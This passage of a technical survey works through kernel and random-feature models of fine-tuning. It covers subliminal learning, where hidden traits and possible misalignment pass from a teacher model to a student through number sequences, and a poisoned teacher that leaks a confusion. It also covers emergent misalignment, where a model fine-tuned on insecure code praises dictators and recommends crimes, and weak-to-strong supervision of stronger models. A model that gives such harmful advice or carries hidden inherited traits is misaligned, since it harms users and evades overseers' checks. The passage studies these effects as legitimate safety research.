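With α = 0.6, as in the experiments, the exponent is −0.375, and doubling the training time cuts the loss by 23%. The exponent for the amount of data is the same, because a rarer skill needs a larger data set before it appears at all. If compute is the number of weights times training time, and developers split it optimally between the two, the exponent is −α/(α + 2), and doubling the compute cuts the loss by 15%. The network still learns each skill abruptly, but with many skills the small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve.

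This result depends on the assumptions that skill frequencies follow an exact power law and that every input requires exactly one skill, so learning one skill never helps or hinders another. But a sentence of real text requires spelling, grammar and facts together, and these share features. The theory also derives the exponent of the loss from the exponent of the frequencies, so it can predict a language model's loss exponent only if someone can measure the frequencies of the model's skills without using the loss curve.

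Feature learning can also change scaling-law exponents. Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Bordelon and co-authors in which nonlinear feature learning improves the scaling law. This agrees in direction with the experiments on dogs and horses in the previous section, where a trained network's error fell faster with more data than its kernel's error did.

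## Fine-tuning treated as one small linear step

Developers adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller data set. This can change the model's behaviour far beyond that data. A model fine-tuned on insecure code may start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects, and one fine-tuned on lists of numbers may acquire a preference for cats. The simplest explanation treats fine-tuning as a small step in the weights, so the linearised network from the section on kernels applies. Training on one input then changes the model's behaviour on every other input that has a nonzero kernel with it.

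### How close fine-tuning stays to its linearisation

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to some of them. They added a penalty, with strength λ, on the squared distance from the starting weights. The two tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2). The table compares each fine-tuned model with its linearised counterpart. The KL divergence measures how far apart their probabilities are.

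| Task | Penalty λ | Distance moved by weights | Gap in outputs | KL divergence | Accuracy of fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

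A penalty of 10 keeps the weights much closer to their starting point with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gap in outputs shrinks by only about a fifth. On SST-2, a weak penalty even widens it. The remaining differences are not small. If the KL divergence is an average per example in natural-log units, 0.54 is roughly the divergence between a 96% forecast and a coin toss. The title therefore overstates the result, since the measurements show only that a penalty can bring fine-tuning closer to linear. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that Malladi and co-authors had earlier found kernel behaviour in some fine-tuning but not all.

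Their theorem has a similar limitation. With the penalty, the bound on the distance moved is a constant divided by λ instead of growing with training time. But the bound on the gap in outputs grows with training time even with the penalty, so it is of little use for long runs.

The kernel was more useful for predicting which tasks are hard. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed its condition number from only 32 training examples. This is the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, with a small constant added to both. For one choice of trainable weights, the condition number ranked four tasks in exact order of their accuracy after fine-tuning. On the largest data set, the calculation took about four minutes, while training took nearly 13 hours. Four tasks is a small sample, though, and the condition number was a poor guide to which weights to train on a given task.

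### A preference passed on through numbers

These measurements concern the task the model trains on. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and co-authors described in 2025, is a harder case because the training data seem to have nothing to do with the behaviour that changes. Using a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), they told a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls as well. Misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

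*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher biased towards cats. The original model named cats as its favourite animal in 3.1% of 2,000 responses. The figure was 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher and 91.1% for a student trained on numbers from the biased teacher, so fine-tuning on numbers alone does not explain the increase. Transfer usually fails if teacher and student come from different models, which suggests that the numbers contain no generally readable message.

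Cloud and co-authors also devised a version small enough to analyse. A network that classifies handwritten digits has ten class outputs and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the class outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's class outputs. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports 100 repetitions with three auxiliary outputs. Students classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

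### The one-step theorem

Cloud and co-authors explain the transfer with a theorem about a single small step. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, δ the small shift that training has given the teacher, and g(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀) the gradient of the output at x. To first order, the teacher's output at x exceeds the student's by g(x)·δ. The student takes one gradient step, at rate η, on half the squared difference between the two outputs at some inputs xᵢ. Its weights move by

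Δ = η Σᵢ (g(xᵢ)·δ) g(xᵢ).

The inner product of this move with the teacher's shift is

δ·Δ = η Σᵢ (g(xᵢ)·δ)².

Because a sum of squares cannot be negative, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's training left its outputs at every xᵢ unchanged to first order.

If the teacher's shift was itself one gradient step on some loss L, at rate ε, then δ = −ε∇L(θ₀). The student's step changes that loss by about

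∇L(θ₀)·Δ = −(η/ε) Σᵢ (g(xᵢ)·δ)²,

which is never positive. The student gets better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, whatever inputs it trains on.

A linear model f(x) = w·x, whose gradient with respect to w is x, shows how loose this guarantee is. Suppose the teacher's weights shift by (1, 0), the only training input is (1, 2) and the learning rate is 0.1. The teacher's output on that input is 1 higher than the student's, so the student's weights move by 0.1 · 1 · (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2). This step takes the first component a tenth of the way to the teacher's, but it also changes the second component, which the teacher's shift left unchanged. Over many steps the student's total shift converges to (0.2, 0.4), where its output on (1, 2) matches the teacher's. Its output on (1, 0) has then risen by 0.2, a fifth of the teacher's change. On (0, 1) it has risen by 0.4, although the teacher's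 output there did not change.

More varied inputs cancel the sideways movement. If we add a second input, (1, −2), the two inputs contribute (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, −0.2) to the first step. The student therefore moves by (0.2, 0), straight towards the teacher. Random inputs with equal variance in every direction also move the student straight towards the teacher on average.

The shared start is essential, as a network with a single hidden number shows. The network multiplies its input by θ, then multiplies the result by a to get the class output and by b to get the auxiliary output. The teacher starts with θ = 1, a = 2 and b = −1, the input is always 1, and training changes only θ. Suppose training raises the teacher's θ to 1.5, so its class output rises from 2 to 3 and its auxiliary output falls from −1 to −1.5. A student with the same starting values must also raise θ to 1.5 to match the teacher's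 auxiliary output, so its class output rises to 3 too. A student that started with a = −2 instead would match the auxiliary output with the same change in θ, but its class output would fall from −2 to −3.

### From one step to many

Li and colleagues turn this argument into a kernel calculation for networks whose class and auxiliary outputs are both linear in the last hidden layer. After one small teacher step on a digit, the student's first step changes its class outputs on that digit by a positive multiple of

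−MMᵀ∇ℓ, with M = W_z K_g W_hᵀ.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its class outputs, W_z and W_h are the weights from the hidden layer to the class and auxiliary outputs, and K_g is a kernel that measures how training on the noise image changes the hidden layer's response to the digit. Multiplying a vector by a matrix of the form MMᵀ never reverses its direction. In the example with one hidden number, M is ab, so the student's change has the factor a²b², which is positive whatever the signs of a and b.

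The formula leads to three predictions, which Li and colleagues tested on digits. First, transfer should require the student and teacher to start from the same weights. A student that shared the teacher's starting weights scored 75.2%, while one with different starting weights scored 9.5%. Second, transfer should pass through the layers that both sets of outputs share. Training only those layers gave 73.1%, while training only the auxiliary output weights left the student at 8.4%, no better than before. Third, having few auxiliary outputs should limit transfer, because the rank of W_hᵀW_h, which appears inside MMᵀ, cannot exceed their number. Accuracy rose steeply with the first few auxiliary outputs and levelled off somewhere between five and ten. Random noise was also a better training input than real digits, as the linear example would suggest, because noise covers more directions.

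Li and colleagues' language-model results match their expectations less closely. Teachers that continued random numbers passed on the preference for cats at a rate of 90.8%, compared with 63.1% for those that answered prompts of random gibberish and 34.3% for those that answered medical questions. Li and colleagues expect the least structured prompts to transfer most, which explains why medical questions came last but not why numbers did so much better than gibberish.

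The theorem covers one step, but real teachers and students take thousands. To extend their formula to many steps, Li and colleagues split the student's update into three parts. One keeps the form MMᵀ, one comes from changing gradients, and one comes from the teacher's other training examples. They assert without proof that the last two average out over time.

Moving towards a teacher that has taken many steps need not improve a student's performance on the teacher's task. Suppose a linear teacher starts from zero and trains to completion on two examples, input (1, −1) with label 1 and input (0, 1) with label 0. It ends at (1, 0), the same shift as before. A student that takes the step (0.1, 0.2) from the same starting point gets closer to the teacher's weights, but its loss on the teacher's two examples rises from 0.5 to 0.625. This can happen because the teacher's first gradient step pointed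 along (1, −1), and its later steps turned the total shift away from that direction. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether moving towards such a teacher improves performance in networks.

At each step of the student's training in the small digit network experiment, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the auxiliary outputs with the gradient that would improve digit classification. The two pointed partly the same way on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions. Two random directions in a space of about 270,000 dimensions, one for each of the network's weights, typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. The alignment is thus weak, but larger and more consistent than chance.

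They then removed the part of each update that helped classification. Test accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the weak alignment causes the transfer. However, the intervention did not remove updates that harmed classification, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from harm that useful updates would otherwise have outweighed. The intervention also requires the gradient of the hidden trait, which a developer who did not know about the trait could not compute. A milder remedy, which penalises departures from the original model early in training, weakened the alignment but left accuracy at 49%.

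The linear approximation should break down when the teacher has moved far from the starting point it shares with the student. Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* by raising the teacher's step size while keeping the number of training passes fixed. As the teacher moved further, the student's accuracy on digits first rose, because the teacher had more to pass on, and then fell. They attribute the fall to the failure of the linear approximation. This is plausible, but they measured how much the student learned, not how the gradients aligned, so the fall could have another cause.

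Zhang and Chen also studied a more realistic leak. A network learned to classify both digits and clothing, and they then trained a poisoned teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student matched only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. If J contains the gradients of those outputs with respect to the weights, the part of the teacher's shift that a linearised student can recover is approximately

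δ_visible = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹Jδ,

where λ is a small constant. With J = (1, 2), δ = (1, 0) and λ = 0, this gives (0.2, 0.4), the end point of the linear student above. To predict transfer, Zhang and Chen computed how far δ_visible moves the network towards the confusion, as a fraction of what δ does. For the linear model and the input (1, 0), that fraction is 0.2.

The fraction was close to zero for convolutional networks, 0.11 for a very narrow fully connected network and 0.73 for a quantum circuit trained as a classifier. The students' confusion rates, relative to their teachers', were about 0, 0.41 and 0.95, respectively. The linear calculation ranked the architectures correctly but underestimated transfer in the fully connected network by a factor of nearly four. In fully connected networks, both the fraction and the actual transfer were lower at larger widths, so success with purpose-built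 auxiliary outputs does not imply that an ordinary classifier transfers as much.

### Prompted teachers and steering vectors

In most of the language-model experiments, teacher and student have identical weights and differ only in the system prompt, so the shift δ is zero and the theorem does not apply as stated. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an account based on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Adding a suitable fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the activations can push a model towards a trait. In this account, the system prompt acts on the teacher much as a steering vector would, and fine-tuning builds a similar vector into the student.

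The teacher's vector is the average difference that the prompt makes to the teacher's activations. Removing this vector while the teacher generated numbers almost eliminated the transfer, and adding it without any prompt produced data that passed on the trait. In the student, undoing the change along its learned vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Of the vectors for 16 animals, four had no effect when used to steer the original model, and students also failed to learn those four animals. The theorem on its own doesn't explain why some traits transfer and others don't.

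The two accounts are partly compatible. Adding a fixed vector to the activations has the same effect as changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. If the student could train that bias, δ would be the steering vector and, by the theorem, training would move the student towards it. Blank and colleagues found that the gradient on the teacher's data had a small, consistent component along the teacher's vector. The theorem gives a reason for the student to move in this direction, and their account adds what the direction means inside the model.

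The choice of optimiser is a more serious difficulty. In Blank and colleagues' language models, plain stochastic gradient descent reached a similarly low training loss but did not transfer the trait. Transfer required an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Blank and colleagues attribute the failure to a few weights with very large gradients, which dominate the plain updates. But a single plain step was enough in the small networks of Cloud and co-authors. Blank and colleagues also mention concurrent work in which carefully tuned plain gradient descent did transfer a trait in language models, but they could not reproduce that result.

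The theorem's guarantee does not extend to Adam, whose first step moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of that weight's gradient. Let the teacher's shift be (1, −2) and the training input (3, 1). A plain gradient step at rate 0.1 moves a linear student by (0.3, 0.1), which brings it closer to the teacher. Adam's first step at the same rate moves it by (0.1, 0.1), which takes it further away. In these language models, however, the optimiser covered by the theorem failed and Adam worked. These results do not strictly contradict the theorem, which does not specify how large the transfer will be, but the theorem cannot explain them without further assumptions about the gradients.

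Whether a student acquires the traits also depends on which weights are trained. None of the three language models that Blank and colleagues tested acquired them when all weights were trainable, whereas LoRA students did. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that the data can contain a trait even when the student fails to acquire it. With the weights fixed, the training loss is lowest on average under the system prompt that generated the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts therefore searched for the prompt that best predicted the numbers, and in 18 of 20 runs they found one that named the right animal.

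The search also succeeded with data from which an ordinary student learned no preference. When Hu and colleagues trained only the student's embedding matrix, which turns words into vectors, the preference appeared in some models that had shown no sign of it. In a linearised network, the kernel is a sum over the trainable weights, so changing which weights are trained should change what a student learns. But nobody has computed these kernels and shown that they predict which students acquire the preference.

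### Emergent misalignment

In subliminal learning, the student acquires something its teacher already had. Emergent misalignment is harder to explain, because fine-tuning on a narrow task produces misbehaviour that was not in the training data. Betley and co-authors fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned on the same kind of code presented as material for a security course.

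There are two main explanations for why fine-tuning on narrow bad data changes a model's behaviour more broadly. The model may treat the data as evidence about what kind of author to imitate, and then imitate that author on other subjects too. Or training may change weights that also govern unrelated behaviour. Both explanations can take a first-order form, in which the connection between narrow and broad behaviour exists before fine-tuning begins.

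Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for such an early connection. They recorded a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions. Misalignment generally grew as the training loss fell. They tried several step-size schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task as well with much less misalignment. They also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated ones, but both caused some, so fine-tuning may cause part of the effect by eroding earlier safety training.

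In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a connection between fine-tuning data and misaligned answers in the first training step. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct questions unrelated to code, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and measured the difference in log-probability between the two answers. He then computed, to first order and without training the model, how Adam's first step on a data set would change this difference.

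The first step on insecure code shifted the difference towards the misaligned answers. The shift was larger than for the same code with an educational framing, both on average and in 69% of the groups of questions, but the excess was only about 7% of the shift that the two data sets had in common. Ordinary harmless chat had a stronger effect than insecure code. The cosine between the first step and the direction that favours misaligned answers was 0.023 for chat and 0.019 for insecure code, compared with about 0.000003 for a random direction. The first-order effect is therefore real, but almost any text produces it, and its size does not indicate which data sets are harmful.

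The first step predicted which questions would change most, and did so well for a linear calculation, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 between prediction and outcome over up to 375 steps. But it failed on the most important comparison, between insecure code and the educational version. In freely written answers, the models trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of what Betley and co-authors had found.

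Nadaf then tried to block the effect. He ran the unmodified model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The activations differed mostly along a few directions, which overlapped across medicine, finance, sport and code. Removing these directions from the activations throughout a later fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the identified directions to the unmodified model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Removing them from the weight gradients during fine-tuning, rather than from the activations, had no effect, with misaligned answer rates of 26.6% and 26.7%.

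These results rule out a simple first-order account in which a few weight directions carry the whole effect, but they are compatible with one in which many directions do. In the two-weight model f(x) = abx, freezing b does not stop the output from changing, because training can change a instead. Preventing any change requires fixing the output itself. Removing directions from the activations works like fixing the output, but it also changes the function the network computes and all its gradients, so linearising the altered network would give a different kernel. The result therefore shows that these activations matter, but not whether training stayed linear.

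The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on, so the directions may be necessary for learning bad advice of any kind, not just for spreading it. All of Nadaf's results come from one model of one size.

None of these studies solves a model of emergent misalignment, but a small kernel example shows what a solution might look like. Let f(x) be a model's tendency to misbehave, and let the kernel between two questions be 4 if they come from the same domain and 1 if they don't. The 1 represents a general notion of a careless author, and the other 3 represents what is specific to the domain. Kernel regression that starts from zero and learns f = 1 on code then predicts 1/4 in every other domain. If it learns f = 1 in four domains, its prediction for a fifth rises to 4/7. This matches the direction of Nadaf's finding that a fixed amount of bad data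 does more damage when spread over four domains.

The example works because it assumes the numbers 1 and 3. To predict anything about a language model, a theorist would have to derive them from the model before fine-tuning, and explain why the same code has one effect when presented as a vulnerability and another when presented as a security lesson. The gradients that Nadaf measured are a starting point, but harmless chat ranks above insecure code on that measure.

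## Random-feature models of a strong model supervised by a weaker one

If AI systems become more capable than the people who check their work, some of the labels they train on will be wrong, and they may learn the mistakes along with the task. A more hopeful outcome is weak-to-strong generalisation, where a capable student trained on a less capable supervisor's labels outperforms the supervisor. In the regressions on model collapse, each model reproduced all of its predecessor's error because it fitted the labels by plain least squares. A student trained with a ridge penalty or early stopping can avoid learning some of the error. In solvable models, this works when the supervisor's errors lie in directions that the student is slow to learn.

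### GPT-4 trained on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by replacing the human supervisor with a small language model. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered,

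PGR = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a supervisor roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. In reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to how developers use human supervision, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably not be enough for superhuman models.

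Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On chess, results improved when a series of increasingly large models was trained, each on the labels of the one before. Neither method worked in every setting, and reward models remained far from the ceiling.

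Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy measured against correct labels often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the recovery, but finding that moment required correct labels. Surprisingly, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones.

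### A student that shrinks the labels

An example with two modes (defined in the section on kernels) reproduces the effect. The student's kernel has eigenvalue μ = 1 for the first mode and μ = 0.01 for the second. The student uses ridge regression to fit the supervisor's labels on an unlimited number of inputs.

If the supervisor's coefficient on a mode is c_sup, the student chooses its own coefficient c to minimise

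(c − c_sup)² + λc²/μ.

The penalty contains 1/μ because a mode with a small eigenvalue takes large weights to express. Setting the derivative to zero gives

c = μ/(μ + λ) · c_sup.

With λ = 0.05, the student keeps 95% of the supervisor's coefficient on the strong mode but only 17% on the weak one. The table shows the results when the true coefficients are 1 and 0.

| Supervisor's coefficients | Student's coefficients | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
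|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 and 0 | 0.67 and 0 | 0.09 | 0.111 |
| 1.3 and 0 | 1.24 and 0 | 0.09 | 0.057 |

The student removes most of the supervisor's error in the weak mode. An error of −0.3 in the strong mode gets worse, because the penalty shrinks a coefficient that is already too small. The same shrinkage happens to help when the supervisor overestimates the strong mode.

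Write s for the factor μ/(μ + λ), v for the true coefficient and e for the supervisor's error. The student's error on a mode is then

s·e − (1 − s)·v.

The student inherits a fraction s of the supervisor's error and loses a fraction 1 − s of the truth. A good penalty must therefore lie between the eigenvalues of the modes that matter and those of the modes that contain the errors. With no penalty, the student copies the supervisor. With λ = 0.5, the student's error in the first row would be 0.11, worse than the supervisor's. The best penalty depends on the true coefficients, which a developer with only a weak supervisor does not know.

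Early stopping again acts much like a ridge penalty. By time t = 5, gradient flow started at zero has fit 99% of the supervisor's coefficient on the strong mode and 5% of its coefficient on the weak mode.

### Why a narrow teacher's errors are slow to learn

The example assumes that the supervisor's error lies in the weak mode. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study a model in which the error arises there without that assumption. The supervisor, or teacher, and the student are random-feature networks that differ only in width. The teacher trains on unlimited correct data, so all its error comes from having too few neurons. The infinitely wide student starts from zero and follows gradient flow on the teacher's outputs until a chosen stopping time.

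Each random neuron responds to a mixture of modes. A narrow teacher can combine its neurons to approximate a strong mode, but the combination also contains small amounts of many weak modes, and the teacher has too few neurons to cancel them. The student learns the strong mode quickly and the weak ones slowly.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive formulas for both errors. The teacher's number of neurons m fixes a constant ν through

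m = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + ν).

The same equation determined k in kernel regression without a penalty, but here neurons take the place of examples. If the target is a single mode with eigenvalue μ and coefficient 1, the teacher's error is ν/(μ + ν).

The kernel from that section has ten modes of eigenvalue 1 and a thousand of eigenvalue 0.001. With this kernel, a teacher with 19 neurons has ν = 0.1, so its error on a strong mode is 0.091. Oliveira and Paquette's formula for the student gives the following values, which are only illustrative because the formula is meant for large networks.

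| Training time of student | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.183 |
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.091 |

At time 1, the student has not yet learned the target. Between times 10 and 100, its error is about a sixth of the teacher's, and by time 10,000 it has copied the teacher completely. If the target is one of the weak modes, the teacher's error is 0.99 and the student does no better at any stopping time.

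### How large the gain can be

Even if training stops at the best time, a student that starts from zero cannot remove all of the teacher's error. Suppose the target is one mode with coefficient 1 and the teacher is the best fit that its neurons allow, with error L. The teacher then understates the target, giving it a coefficient of 1 − L, and the rest of its output consists of unwanted modes with a total squared size of L − L². The student can discard the unwanted modes, but gradient flow from zero can only shrink the teacher's coefficients, so the student's coefficient on the target is at most 1 − L. Its error is therefore at least L², which is 0.008 in the example above.

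For targets made of several modes, Medvedev and colleagues prove a slightly weaker limit of ¾L². Neither limit applies to a student fine-tuned from a pretrained model, because such a student may represent part of the target before it is trained on any labels.

How close a student can get to the limit depends on the network. For linear random-feature networks, Medvedev and colleagues show that the student's error can be of order L². For ReLU networks, they prove an exponent of 1.49, assuming that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. Oliveira and Paquette raise this to 2, under a similar assumption, when all the modes in the target are polynomials of the same degree on a sphere. With a teacher error of 0.01, the student's error could then be 0.0001 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. If the student could fit correct labels perfectly, this would be a recovery of 99% in squared error.

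The result for mixed targets is closer to a realistic task. With inputs in d dimensions, a ReLU teacher with d^α neurons can learn polynomials of degree below α. If every part of the target has degree below α, stopping the student's training at any time within a certain range lowers its error by a power of d. The student must train long enough to learn the highest degree in the target, but not long enough to learn degrees near α, where the teacher's errors are concentrated.

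The improvement may still be less than quadratic, because different parts of the target need different stopping times. In one example with d⁵ neurons, the target is mostly of degree two with a very small part of degree four. By the time the student has learned the small part, it has also copied some of the teacher's degree-four errors, and its best error is of order L^(5/3).

In another example, the teacher has d³ neurons, and a share of the target proportional to 1/d is of degree four, which the teacher cannot represent. The teacher's error is small, also of order 1/d, but most of it comes from this degree-four part. No stopping time for the student's training then improves on the teacher's error by more than a constant factor. A good supervisor must therefore represent every part of the task to some extent, and a low error rate does not guarantee that it does.

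### When the student's error falls faster with data

Real supervisors learn from limited and noisy data. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the teacher on n true labels with added noise and study how quickly the teacher's and student's errors fall as n grows. Both models use random features and a ridge penalty, and the student is trained only on the teacher's labels for new inputs. The ith eigenvalue is i^(−α), with α above 1, and the target's ith coefficient is i^(−(1+2αr)/2). A larger r concentrates the target more in the modes with large eigenvalues.

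The simplest case is the one with very many features. Suppose the teacher's penalty lets it fit about n^z modes. For r up to 1, the error from the modes it misses falls as n^(−2αrz) and the error from fitted noise as n^(−(1−z)). The best choice, z = 1/(1 + 2αr), makes these equal and gives an error of order

n^(−2αr/(1+2αr)).

With α = 2 and r = 0.5, the best z is 1/3 and the error falls as n^(−2/3). A teacher with too small a penalty might have z = 0.8, so its error falls only as n^(−0.2). The student's error still falls as n^(−2/3) if it has enough teacher-labelled inputs and the right penalty. A developer would need 100,000 times as many correct labels to cut the teacher's error by a factor of ten, but only 32 times as many to cut the student's error by the same factor. The student can reach this rate even if the teacher's error does not fall with n.

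The student gains here by correcting for the teacher's poorly chosen regularisation penalty. Wu and colleagues show that if the teacher's penalty is already optimal, no student trained only on the teacher's labels can improve the exponent. Moniri and Hassani had earlier found that a student can compensate for a teacher with too little regularisation.

A wider student can gain in a different way when the teacher has too few features. For targets with r above 1/2, the student can then improve the exponent even if the teacher's labels contain no noise. This requires a particular combination of widths, penalties and sample sizes, and the gain disappears if the student has unlimited teacher-labelled data.

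Wu and colleagues proved their formulas accurate for some of these cases, but not for an exponent of 2/3. Their simulations with 20,000 Gaussian features nonetheless agreed closely with the predicted errors. The formulas also matched the test error of random-feature students on handwritten digits.

In several of these models, the "strong" student can improve on its teacher when something limits what it learns. When Wu and colleagues give the student unlimited teacher-labelled data, it improves the exponent only if it has fewer features than the teacher. The regression model in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) deliberately limits the student, for example by training it for fewer steps, so that it filters out noise in the teacher's weak modes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives both models the same features and no penalty, and the student can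 still do better, depending on how many examples the teacher labels for it. This may be because a small number of examples leaves the weak modes mostly unlearned, much as a ridge penalty does (see the section on kernels).

These students outperform their teachers because they are limited in how closely they can fit the teachers' labels, whereas the hope for superhuman AI is that the student will do better because it has more knowledge than its supervisor. The wide student of Medvedev and colleagues is a better model of that case, although its training also has to be stopped early.

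### Systematic errors in human supervision

Applying any of these results to people requires knowing where human errors lie among the modes of the student's kernel. Isolated slips, such as misreading one answer in fifty, probably spread over many weak modes, but systematic errors may not. Suppose evaluators overrate long answers, and the student represents length as prominently as quality, with eigenvalue 1 for both. The true coefficients are 1 for quality and 0 for length, but the evaluators' labels give length a coefficient of 0.3. With the penalty of 0.05 from the ridge example, the student's coefficients are 0.95 and 0.29, and its error is 0.084, only slightly below the labels' error of 0.09. More labels from the same evaluators would not help, because they share the bias.

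Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have clear internal representations of human behaviour, which would make "what a human would say" easy to learn. Their student models may have had no such representation of a small language model's mistakes. If so, experiments with weak models as supervisors understate how hard it will be for people to supervise stronger models. Burns and colleagues also note that GPT-4's pretraining data contained human-level answers to many of the tasks, whereas a superhuman model's data will not contain superhuman answers in the same way.

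They also ran the most direct test of the condition on errors. In initial experiments with different kinds of supervisor error, students generalised better when the errors were harder for them to imitate. Their main experiments agree with the theory in some other respects. Accuracy rose and then fell during training, as the early-stopping analysis predicts, and recovery on the language and chess tasks increased with the quality of the supervisor, as the L² limit would suggest. On chess, however, recovery fell as the student grew, which is hard to reconcile with an account that attributes the gain to the student's greater width.

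A student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% after being trained by a supervisor with 70% accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that this is possible because the two models have complementary knowledge. It tests whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training predicts the gain, using 12 pairs of language models and 15 tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion weights and the students 7 to 9 billion. Similarity is practical to measure, but it is only a proxy for the condition in the theory. A student that makes different mistakes from its supervisor may still quickly learn the supervisor's mistakes.

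Xue and co-authors come closer to the condition under which the student does better than the teacher. As Wu and colleagues summarize the result, this happens when the student can represent only a small part of the teacher's mistakes.

### Pretrained knowledge and learned features

Burns and colleagues had already proposed a different explanation, that the weak labels indicate which of GPT-4's existing abilities to use rather than teaching it the task. The random-feature student has no existing abilities, so its success proves that the effect can occur without pretraining, but not that pretraining was unimportant for GPT-4.

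The ridge example can include prior knowledge if the penalty applies to departures from a pretrained coefficient c₀ instead of from zero. The student's coefficient becomes

c = s·c_sup + (1 − s)·c₀.

Suppose pretraining has given the student a coefficient of 0.9 on the strong mode, where the true value is 1 and the supervisor's labels imply 0.7. With λ = 0.05, training almost entirely overwrites the pretrained value, and the student's squared error ends at 0.084, against the supervisor's 0.09. With λ = 1, the student ends at 0.8, halfway between its pretrained value and the labels, and its error is 0.04. A student that started from zero would have an error of 0.42 at that penalty. Pretraining can therefore correct even a systematic error in a strong mode, provided the penalty keeps the student close enough to its pretrained value.

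The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to the loss has a similar effect, which may be why it helped most when the student was much stronger than the supervisor. But a developer has to decide how much to trust the student over the labels. If pretraining had left the student at 0.3, the larger penalty would have made it worse than its supervisor.

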